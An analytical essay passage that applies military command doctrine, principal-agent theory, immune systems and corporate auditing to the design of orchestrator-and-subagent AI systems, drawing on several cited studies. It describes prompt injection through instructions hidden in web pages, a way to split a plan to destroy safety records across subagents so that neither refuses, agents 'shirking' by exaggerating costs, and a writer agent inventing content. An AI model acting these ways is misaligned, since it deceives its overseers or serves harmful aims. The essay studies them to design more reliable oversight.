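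In detailed command, the commander gathers as much information as possible and issues explicit orders that leave subordinates little to decide. Sending reports up and orders down takes time and works badly when communications fail. In mission command, the commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how.

German officers debated the two styles in the late nineteenth century under the names *Befehlstaktik* and *Auftragstaktik*. According to *Understanding Command Approaches*, the first relies on the commander's better knowledge of the wider situation and the second on the subordinate's better knowledge of local conditions. An orchestrator and its subagents divide knowledge in much the same way. In the bus example, the orchestrator has read the city's request and the depot subagent has read the timetable.

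Auftragstaktik grew out of the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. Under this approach, according to the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012), officers had a duty to do whatever they judged the situation required.

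A standard U.S. Army order has five paragraphs, covering the situation, the unit's mission, how the force will carry it out, supplies, and who commands and how to communicate. Under the Army's *Mission Command* (2019), commanders should give each unit a task and its purpose, and add only essential coordinating instructions. The commander's intent gives the broader purpose of the operation, the key tasks of the whole force and the conditions that should exist at the end. It should be no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it without the order in front of them.

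### A bridge and a ford

Suppose a company of soldiers is ordered to hold a bridge until six the next morning. During the night, the enemy starts wading across at a ford two miles upstream, and the company's radio fails. If the company knows only its task, it can obey the order by staying at the bridge while the enemy crosses the river.

The company could guess that its commander wanted to keep the enemy from crossing, in which case most of the soldiers should hurry to the ford. But he might have given the same order because he needed the bridge intact for his own tanks in the morning. Then they should stay, because a few enemy soldiers could blow up an unguarded bridge. If the order had included the words "so that the enemy cannot cross before we evacuate the town", the company would know to send most of its soldiers to the ford.

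If such plans fail one time in five, and a company that doesn't know the purpose then guesses wrong half the time, stating the purpose prevents a wrong decision in one operation out of ten. It makes no difference when the plan works or when the task has only one plausible purpose.

Before departing from an order, even subordinates who know its purpose have to consider whether doing so would further the higher commander's intent and whether it would disrupt other units. If there is time, they should contact their commander first.

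In March 1945, two American armies were to encircle the German forces in the Ruhr by meeting at Paderborn. German resistance stopped the lead tanks of General Collins's corps about ten kilometers short of the town, so Collins contacted the commander of the other army and suggested meeting at Lippstadt instead. Their forces met there on April 1 and trapped nearly 350,000 German soldiers. Collins changed the meeting place to achieve the plan's purpose, and he coordinated the change with the other army.

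The U.S. Army also describes a case of too much initiative. When German forces moved through the Ardennes in May 1940, some commanders felt confined by their assigned routes and ignored the movement plan. Long columns on narrow roads need every unit to keep to the timetable, so each independent decision threatened to delay the units behind. On the second day, General von Kleist threatened offenders with death if conditions got worse.

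### The same order for a subagent

An orchestrator could prompt the depot subagent with only a task: "Find out how many electric buses each of the four depots can charge overnight." Suppose the subagent discovers that the power company can't enlarge the north depot's connection for eight years. It correctly reports that this depot can charge 20 buses. The orchestrator may then conclude that the city can't replace its diesel buses in time.

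If the prompt also says, "The city wants to know whether it can replace all its diesel buses within five years," the subagent has a reason to look for a way around the problem, such as chargers at the ends of the routes or spare capacity at another depot. If the prompt had instead explained that the city was choosing a depot to sell, the subagent would have no reason to look for one, because the low figure would be just what the city needed.

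Stating the purpose would not have prevented the original mismatch between the tariff and the chargers, because neither subagent would have learned what the other had assumed. Armies use coordinating instructions to prevent such mismatches. The flight and landing in an air assault need precise timing, so the commander plans them in more detail than the ground fighting that follows. Similarly, the orchestrator should set the charging speed for both subagents and let each decide how to do its research.

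An experiment could test whether stating the purpose helps by comparing three prompts: the task alone, the task with its true purpose, and the task with an equally long but irrelevant sentence about the city. Half the runs would contain an obstacle like the one at the north depot. If the military explanation is right, stating the purpose should help mainly in those runs. If it helps just as much without an obstacle, the subagents may be working harder because the task sounds important, as Zhou and Ackerman's models seemed to do. A fourth prompt could state a false purpose, which should make subagents adapt in the wrong direction if they use the purpose to adapt.

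### Subordinates who know the doctrine

Soldiers can use a commander's intent only if they are competent and interpret it roughly as the commander does. The U.S. Army therefore treats training, common doctrine and mutual trust as conditions for mission command. Common doctrine matters most when a commander must assemble a force from units that have never worked together.

In 1864 General Grant told General Sherman what he wanted done and left him free to decide how, but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman replied by restating the purpose of the campaign in his own words, so Grant could see that he had understood it. An orchestrator could likewise ask each subagent for a short plan before it starts work.

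The U.S. Army has had trouble practicing the mission command it teaches. In the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, the head of its training command, acknowledged that many in the Army found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders said years of mandatory training had left junior leaders too few opportunities to lead.

Subagents that run on the same model have an advantage here because their shared training probably leads them to interpret an instruction in similar ways, even if they have never worked together. But soldiers also build trust by watching one another perform, and an orchestrator may know nothing about how well a subagent performed on earlier tasks. The model's developer can partly make up for this by testing the model thousands of times, far more often than an army could test a lieutenant.

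In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, based partly on research about human organizations. They borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can hinder communication and lead to errors. A senior person may leave out instructions that seem obvious, and a junior person may not dare to object. Tomašev and his colleagues expect a similar problem among AI agents, because a model trained to follow instructions and please its user may be less likely to challenge a request. The risk is probably greatest when a large model directs smaller, cheaper ones.

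### What Anthropic's subagents had to be told

In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic described an orchestrator that at first gave its subagents short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then taught the orchestrator to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

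Most of this would fit in a mission order. The boundaries resemble those an army draws between units to keep them out of each other's way. The guidance on tools and sources is closer to detailed command, because it tells the subagent how to work. These subagents needed more direction than Sherman did, though newer models may need less.

Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an order, deliberately leaves the method to subordinates, and states the limits of their freedom. A short prompt may also leave the method open, but it leaves out the purpose. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that AI agents interpret vague instructions for themselves, which gives them more discretion over how to carry out a task.

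Developers also now recommend giving reasons for instructions. Anthropic's guide to prompting its models contrasts a bare ban on ellipses with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A model given this reason can also avoid other unpronounceable symbols that the prompt doesn't ban. In the constitution it published for its models in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and it explains the reasons for the rules it does set. These documents show what one developer believes works, but they don't measure how much giving reasons helps.

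### A manager that can send work back

Armies also rely on a superior's power to reject a subordinate's work. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested the effect of this power in teams of five AI agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. A hierarchical team and a flat team, with the same models in the same roles, each wrote one business report on each of 43 gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. The hierarchical team's manager could order a worker to revise its output, at most twice per report, while the flat team's manager could only comment.

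Five language models graded the 86 reports from 1 to 5. The flat teams averaged slightly higher on usefulness (4.72 against 4.62) and led by about the same margin on clarity. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens. Nearly all the reports gave the laptops' specifications correctly, so the managers had almost no such errors to catch.

The gap between the hierarchical and flat teams seems to have arisen during revision. The hierarchical teams' first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports in length, vocabulary and the number of hedging words like "may" and "could". When the manager ordered changes, the writer typically kept 88% of its draft and softened its claims, adding about two hedging words per 1,000 words. In the 11 cases where the manager never ordered changes, the hierarchical reports did no worse than the flat ones.

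These results are tentative. The difference in grades is small, and the finding on clarity depends on which judges are included. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports, and one preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 while the other preferred it in only 7 of 19. The teams also differed in what their managers read, as well as in authority. The hierarchical manager read all the work so far after each step, while the flat manager read only the latest output.

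Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and does harm when the manager can only give opinions. Their data support the second claim better than the first. They could check only the specifications in the reports against a known answer, and authority made no difference there. The evidence that authority helps with checkable work comes from other studies, such as Wang and colleagues' test of an AI company.

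The most interesting result for the military model is that the writers complied even though the managers couldn't punish them. Orders can therefore change what subagents do without anything like a court-martial. But the writers complied largely by using more cautious wording, and their analysis didn't necessarily improve. The experiment didn't test whether explaining the purpose of a revision would have helped.

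### One commander at a time

Unity of command means that every mission has a single responsible commander and no unit takes orders from two commanders at once. This may be impossible when several countries or agencies work together, so they have to agree on common objectives instead. The principle predicts trouble when AI agents receive incompatible instructions and have no common superior to resolve the conflict, as in Anthropic's test with three programming languages. But a common superior isn't always necessary, since Kim and colleagues' groups of equals did about as well as groups under an orchestrator.

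Unity of command also requires subordinates to know whose instructions are orders. A soldier won't obey a command he finds on an enemy leaflet, but a language model receives its prompt, search results and other agents' messages all as text. It can therefore follow an instruction hidden in a web page as if it were an order.

Anthropic's constitution says that a subagent should treat its orchestrator's instructions much as it would a user's, while the orchestrator should treat what a subagent sends back as information rather than as orders. This reproduces the military arrangement in which subordinates take orders from their superiors and report back to them. If every agent followed this rule, a subagent that had picked up a hidden instruction couldn't command the orchestrator, though it could still mislead it.

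### Orders that soldiers must refuse

Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly criminal ones. Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, argued at his court-martial that he had followed orders. The military courts held that this was no excuse if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the orders were unlawful. When it is less clear whether an order is lawful, American soldiers must presume that it is, and they disobey at their own risk.

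Anthropic's constitution says its models should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks them to, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

The duty to refuse works only if the subordinate can recognize the crime. Suppose someone wants an AI system to destroy safety records before an inspection. A subagent that receives the full request will probably refuse. But an orchestrator could ask one subagent to list all files from a certain period and another to delete the files on the list. Neither prompt looks criminal, so the military model predicts that both subagents will comply.

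Tomašev and colleagues describe this danger with another term from research on organizations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate who accepts an authority follows without questioning them. They argue that for current AI systems this zone includes almost everything that doesn't violate a firm safety rule. If one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, a misunderstanding or a harmful request can pass down the whole chain. They want agents to notice when an apparently harmless request is ambiguous in its context, and then to question it or ask a human.

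Including the purpose in every prompt would help here, because the subagent that deletes the files would know about the inspection. But someone who wanted to misuse the system could leave the purpose out or lie about it. A refusal also protects nobody if the orchestrator gives the task to another subagent. Shen and colleagues' simulated firms similarly carried on without members who objected.

### Generals as delegates

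Economists can interpret much of this as a problem of delegation. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver treated elected leaders as principals and the armed forces as their delegates. In Feaver's sense, an officer shirks when he does what the military prefers instead of what the civilians asked for, however hard he works. He might exaggerate the cost of an intervention he opposes, or carry it out slowly.

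In this account, whether officers comply depends on how far their preferences differ from those of the civilians and on how likely the civilians are to punish them for shirking. Suppose a general values getting his way at 10. If the civilians would notice half the time and punish him in half of those cases, the punishment deters him only if he values avoiding it at 40 or more. Feaver argued that American officers shirked more after the Cold War because they disagreed more with civilian leaders and had less reason to expect punishment.

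Feaver also held that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers should give their advice and then carry out a lawful decision even if they think it is a mistake. By this standard, a subagent that thinks electric buses are a bad idea should tell the orchestrator so and then produce an honest estimate.

The writers in Agachan and colleagues' experiment accepted the order to revise but changed little, which may look like shirking. Feaver's explanation of shirking requires a preference that the writers were protecting, and nothing in the experiment points to one. Training to be agreeable could produce the same behavior. Tomašev and colleagues think most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but this could change once agents represent different people and companies. Feaver's model should then fit better, especially if an agent's owner would be penalized for its misconduct.

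### Soldiers without fear

Much of military organization exists because soldiers can die. Drill, comradeship and punishment help keep frightened people at their posts, but a subagent doesn't need them to finish a task. It also has no prospect of promotion and no years of service with the other subagents. According to the U.S. Army, the legal power to enforce orders is part of what distinguishes commanders from other leaders, and an orchestrator doesn't have that power. Subagents probably obey because of their training and their prompt instead.

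Subagents lack these forces, yet the more common worry is that they obey too readily. An army can assume that tired and frightened people will resist a bad order to some extent. Tomašev and colleagues want designers to build some resistance into AI agents, because the agents may not resist otherwise.

Responsibility is another difficulty. A commander can delegate authority but remains accountable for everything his subordinates do with it. An orchestrator cannot be held accountable in this way, so a person or company has to bear the responsibility, even for subagents they never knew existed.

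Military doctrine also favors action, because delay helps the enemy. If soldiers are unsure whether to contact their commander or seize a brief opportunity, the U.S. Army tells them to act, as long as they stay within the commander's intent. Most subagents have no enemy, and their orchestrator can often answer within seconds, so asking is usually better. Asking matters more when nobody can undo the action, and Tomašev and colleagues think this reversibility should determine how much freedom an agent gets. A subagent can safely draft an email without asking, but it should ask before it deletes a database.

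## Auditors, reviewers and immune systems: how faulty parts are caught

An orchestrator can state a task's purpose and limits clearly and still get a wrong answer. Bodies and firms also contain parts that fail, and both put a lot of effort into finding them. Their methods differ largely because cells are much easier to replace than employees.

### Killing a cell, dismissing an employee

Nearly every cell in the human body displays on its surface fragments of the proteins it is making. Immune cells called killer T cells move through the tissues and check these fragments. If a virus has infected a cell or a mutation has altered one of its proteins, a T cell may detect an unfamiliar fragment and make the cell kill itself. Other immune cells attack cells that display too few fragments, so a cell can't escape simply by displaying none.

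Neighboring cells can also get rid of a weak one. In fruit flies, cells with a Minute mutation make proteins slowly. A fly made entirely of such cells develops late but survives, whereas a Minute cell surrounded by normal cells usually dies. The cell's death depends on how it differs from its neighbors, so this mechanism offers no protection against a fault that all the cells share.

Immune cells sometimes kill healthy cells. The body can usually tolerate such mistakes because it replaces billions of cells every day. The mistakes are much more serious where cells don't grow back. In type 1 diabetes, for example, immune cells destroy the cells that make insulin, and the patient needs injections for life.

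Suppose a part is faulty with probability p, a faulty part does harm H if it stays, and replacing it costs R. Replacement is worthwhile if

pH > R

If a faulty cell would do 1,000 times as much harm as the loss of a healthy one, as might be true of a cell that could start a tumor, the body should kill any cell with more than a 0.1% chance of being faulty, although most of the cells killed on such weak evidence would be healthy. If a bad employee does five times as much harm as it costs to replace him, the firm should wait until it is more than 20% sure that he is bad before replacing him.

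Firms therefore collect more evidence before they act, and arrange work so that it leaves evidence. Under separation of duties, one employee orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays the invoice. An employee who wants to pay a fake supplier then needs an accomplice. Auditors compare the firm's records with outside evidence such as bank statements. A firm may fire an employee it catches cheating, which also warns the others.

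Subagents are as easy to replace as cells, since an orchestrator can often start another for a few cents. But they produce written work, so their faults are as hard to find as faults in a firm's work. A T cell's chemical test is quick, but checking the cost summary in the bus example may require reading forty documents.

Shutting down the subagent also achieves less than killing a cell or dismissing an employee. If the orchestrator does so after the subagent has sent its summary, the wrong tariff stays in the report. A subagent that runs only once would not have repeated the mistake anyway, and shutting it down does not deter other subagents.

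The replacement may have the same fault, too. If s is the chance that it does, replacing a suspect is worthwhile only if

pH(1 − s) > R

In a body, s is usually low because the tissue regrows from cells without the mutation. For a subagent, s depends on where the fault came from. If the cost subagent followed an instruction hidden in a web page, a replacement that never opens the page should be fine. If the model tends to assume overnight charging, nearly every copy will make the same assumption, so starting another is pointless however little it costs.

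### Reliable documents from unreliable agents

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, applied separation of duties to AI agents. He argues that human institutions don't rely on every member being trustworthy, and that designers of AI systems shouldn't either. In his view, they should divide the work and the information so that one agent notices another's faults.

Human institutions often limit what a checker knows. Journals hide authors' names from reviewers, and banks forbid their advisers to share clients' secrets with their traders. These barriers depend on people respecting them, since a reviewer can usually find out who wrote a paper. Software can enforce a barrier more strictly, because an agent with no function for opening a document can't open it, regardless of its prompt.

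Waites built a system of seven agents that writes documents. The Composer drafts a text from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic sees the assignment and the draft but not the sources, because a reviewer who knows that the evidence exists may forgive a draft that fails to present it. The Critic scores the draft from 0 to 100, and if the score is below a threshold, usually 85, the draft goes back to the Composer with comments.

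The Corroborator would probably approve the mismatched bus report, because one set of documents supports the tariff and another supports the cables. The Critic would be more likely to notice the problem if the report mentions both charging speeds, because it would read the report as the city does.

Waites reports that the system completed 327 of 474 tasks from early 2026, while 86 failed, 60 ended early and one was still running. The Corroborator judged 733 documents and rejected 381 (52%) for at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points from the first draft to the last. A completed task cost $0.29 on average, which made strict review and repeated drafts affordable.

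These figures show that the agents rejected and revised a lot of work, but they are weak evidence that the final documents were good. The Critic gave both the first and last scores. Because the system kept revising until the Critic approved the draft, the last score would tend to be higher than the first even if the drafts never improved and the scores only fluctuated.

Waites also reports an average improvement of 79%, but that figure depends heavily on projects that started with low scores. One project rose from 28 to 92, an improvement of 229%, while a rise from 60 to 85 is an improvement of 42%.

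A Corroborator that tossed a coin would also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that he takes as a sign of real quality control. To find out how often the Corroborator was right, people would have to check a sample of its verdicts.

In one case, the Composer had to summarize a literature review but received only a list of search results. It first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. A later draft only listed the papers, and the Critic gave it a score of 28. The Composer then refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives, which raised the score to 85. Waites attributes this honesty to the feedback from the two checkers and says nobody told the system to behave this way. However, the Composer's prompt did forbid fabrication, and the system had been reading about institutional design while it worked on the paper, though an earlier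 project without that reading had a similar outcome.

The study has no comparison group, as Waites acknowledges. He proposes comparing the system with a single agent that does all the jobs, and with agents that are only told not to open the sources. If both did at least as well, the enforced barriers would not be what made the system reliable. The system also wrote most of the paper about itself, under his direction.

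Dividing information can also make a group fail, as most groups did in the hidden-profile tests. Waites's design avoids part of this problem because the Composer and the Corroborator see all the sources and only the Critic does not. It may therefore be safer to withhold information from a reviewer than from the agents that do the work.

### Limits on every agent, including the one in charge

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers build large systems out of deliberately limited agents. It cites organisms and firms, among other examples, as systems whose members achieve together what none could alone. A designer can restrict what an agent reads, which tools it uses, how much it remembers and how far ahead it plans.

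For example, they would not let one office assistant read private files, open untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. An instruction hidden in a web page could make such an assistant send the files to a stranger. If the three abilities are split among three agents, the instruction has to pass through more than one of them, and someone can inspect the messages between them.

Limiting what each agent may do should also make faults easier to find. An inspector can check a narrow agent against a short list of what it may read, which tools it may use and what it must return. When something goes wrong, the records may show which agent was responsible, and another agent with the same ability can take over. Hyland and colleagues mention immune systems only in passing, as an example of group members policing one another.

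They worry that the orchestrator could undo all this. If it can read everything, use every tool and direct every other agent, the system again depends on one powerful agent, and the limits on the others don't restrain it. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow powers, having several independent orchestrators check each other, publishing the rules for assigning tasks, and referring dangerous decisions to humans.

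Firms are a better guide than bodies to checking an orchestrator. T cells kill without orders from the brain, so the immune system has no obvious counterpart to an orchestrator. A firm has a chief executive, whose power is a familiar problem. Shareholders elect a board that can dismiss him, and they pay for outside auditors who are supposed to be independent of him.

It is harder to say how limited an orchestrator can be and still coordinate well. In the bus example, it can prevent the mismatch only if it knows enough about tariffs, chargers and timetables to see that they are connected. Hyland and colleagues accept that some tasks need a more general agent and that the overhead of coordination can outweigh the gains from specialization. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' web research tests, strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator, so limiting the orchestrator may sometimes do little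 harm to performance, but this proposal would limit the subagents as well.

Hyland and colleagues present arguments rather than experiments. They argue that several agents are safer than one if a fault has to get past all of them, but note that the chance of a fault doing so is small only if the agents fail independently. Shared training data, shared tools and imitation can all make agents fail together.

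### When the reviewer is a copy

An auditor is a different person from the accountant who kept the books. Immune cells share nearly all their genes with the cells they check, but they differ in the part that does the checking. As a T cell matures, it shuffles the genes for its receptor, the molecule it uses to test other cells. A person has millions of different receptors as a result, so one T cell may recognize what another can't. In both analogies the checker differs from the worker, but a subagent and its reviewer may be copies of the same model.

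Suppose a worker and a reviewer each overlook a fraction q of errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors they overlook. If ρ is 0, the errors one overlooks are no likelier than others to escape the other. If ρ is 1, both overlook exactly the same errors. The chance that both overlook an error is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If q is 10%, the worker overlooks 100 out of 1,000 errors. An independent reviewer catches 90 of those, leaving 10, or 1% of the total. At a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer catches 45, leaving 55, or 5.5%. If the reviewer overlooks the same errors as the worker, it catches none of the 100, and 10% of the total remain. The reviewer overlooks 10% of all errors in each case, so a designer who tested only the reviewer would not notice the difference.

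Copies aren't necessarily identical in this sense, because their contexts and random choices can differ. How much their errors overlap has to be measured.

Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, measured it for copies of two small Qwen models. He calls a small language model with fixed weights, limited memory and a set message format a "cognitive cell" because he builds groups by repeating one unit. He does not claim that the copies work like biological cells.

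The copies answered the same questions many times at a moderate level of randomness. On arithmetic, errors by copies of the smaller model had a correlation of 0.58. For the larger model, the correlation ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across arithmetic, logic and counting. The larger model was more accurate, but its copies were less useful for checking one another. With the randomness turned off, every copy gave the same answer, so the correlation was 1.

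Ferreira uses a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent units a group of N copies is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.58, 64 copies are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent copies can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is also about 1.7. At a correlation of 0.94, the limit is 1.06, so even a huge group is worth barely more than a single copy. Ferreira compares this to averaging many voltmeters of the same design. The average removes random variation, but if the factory calibrated all the voltmeters wrongly, the average is wrong too.

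He also had up to 64 copies of the smaller model vote on arithmetic problems. Raising the randomness lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.37, and voting kept helping in larger groups. At the highest setting, a single copy was right only 47% of the time, but the groups were right 63% of the time. A simple theory of majority voting predicts that when voters are right less than half the time, a group does worse as it grows. Here the right answer could win with less than half the votes because the wrong answers were scattered over many numbers.

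Reviewers who only say whether a piece of work is acceptable probably can't benefit from this, because there are only two possible verdicts and all the mistaken reviewers give the same one.

Letting the copies communicate didn't help either. Ferreira compared a vote among 16 copies with three kinds of interaction that used as many tokens: a debate, a shared board for notes, and a chain in which each copy revised the previous one's answer. Each of the three got 50% of the problems right and the vote got 52%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test used only 60 problems and a very small model, and more capable models may make better use of discussion.

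### Would a different model help?

A designer could have another company's model do the review. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how independent such models are by having each one pick the better of two answers and comparing its choice with a trusted one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

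By the formula for a worker and a reviewer, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases at this correlation, compared with 0.6% if they were independent. Leading models from different companies were also about as correlated with each other (0.42) as three of Google's Gemini models were among themselves (0.40). Using a reviewer from a different company than the worker may therefore add less independence than expected.

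The errors of leading models overlapped much less with those of five small models whose weights anyone can download (a correlation of 0.07). When Hossain and colleagues added these small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%. But reviewers need to be accurate as well as different from one another. The small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without them.

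These judges compared finished answers and did not review a colleague's work, so the correlation between a worker and its reviewer could be higher or lower. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 71 older models, suggests why the two might share mistakes. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A reviewer that solves the problem itself and compares the results will approve a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. As a result, when the models in this study acted as judges, they gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own developer.

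Even a different type of AI judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster at grading. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model.

### Giving the reviewer something else to go on

If changing the model isn't enough, a designer can change what the reviewer knows. A copy of the cost subagent that receives only the one-page summary is likely to find the overnight tariff as reasonable as the original did. If the copy also receives the timetable, it has a reason to object, even though its weights are the same. Some checks don't need a model. A short program could compare the charging speeds in the two estimates, and it would not share a language model's tendencies.

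A review is also useless if the reviewer approves bad work anyway, as a coder did in Shen and colleagues' news task, or has no power to stop it. Separation of duties works in a firm because the employee who pays the invoice can refuse. A reviewing subagent needs a similar power to stop the report, which Waites's Corroborator had.

An experimenter could plant 1,000 known errors in a set of bus reports and record which ones the worker and each of three reviewers miss. The first reviewer would be a copy of the worker with the same documents, the second a copy that also has the timetable, and the third a different model with the worker's documents. The experimenter could then use the errors that both the worker and a reviewer miss to measure the correlation between their misses. If the copy with the timetable misses fewer of the worker's missed errors than the different model does, the designer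 should spend money on better information for the reviewer before paying for another model.
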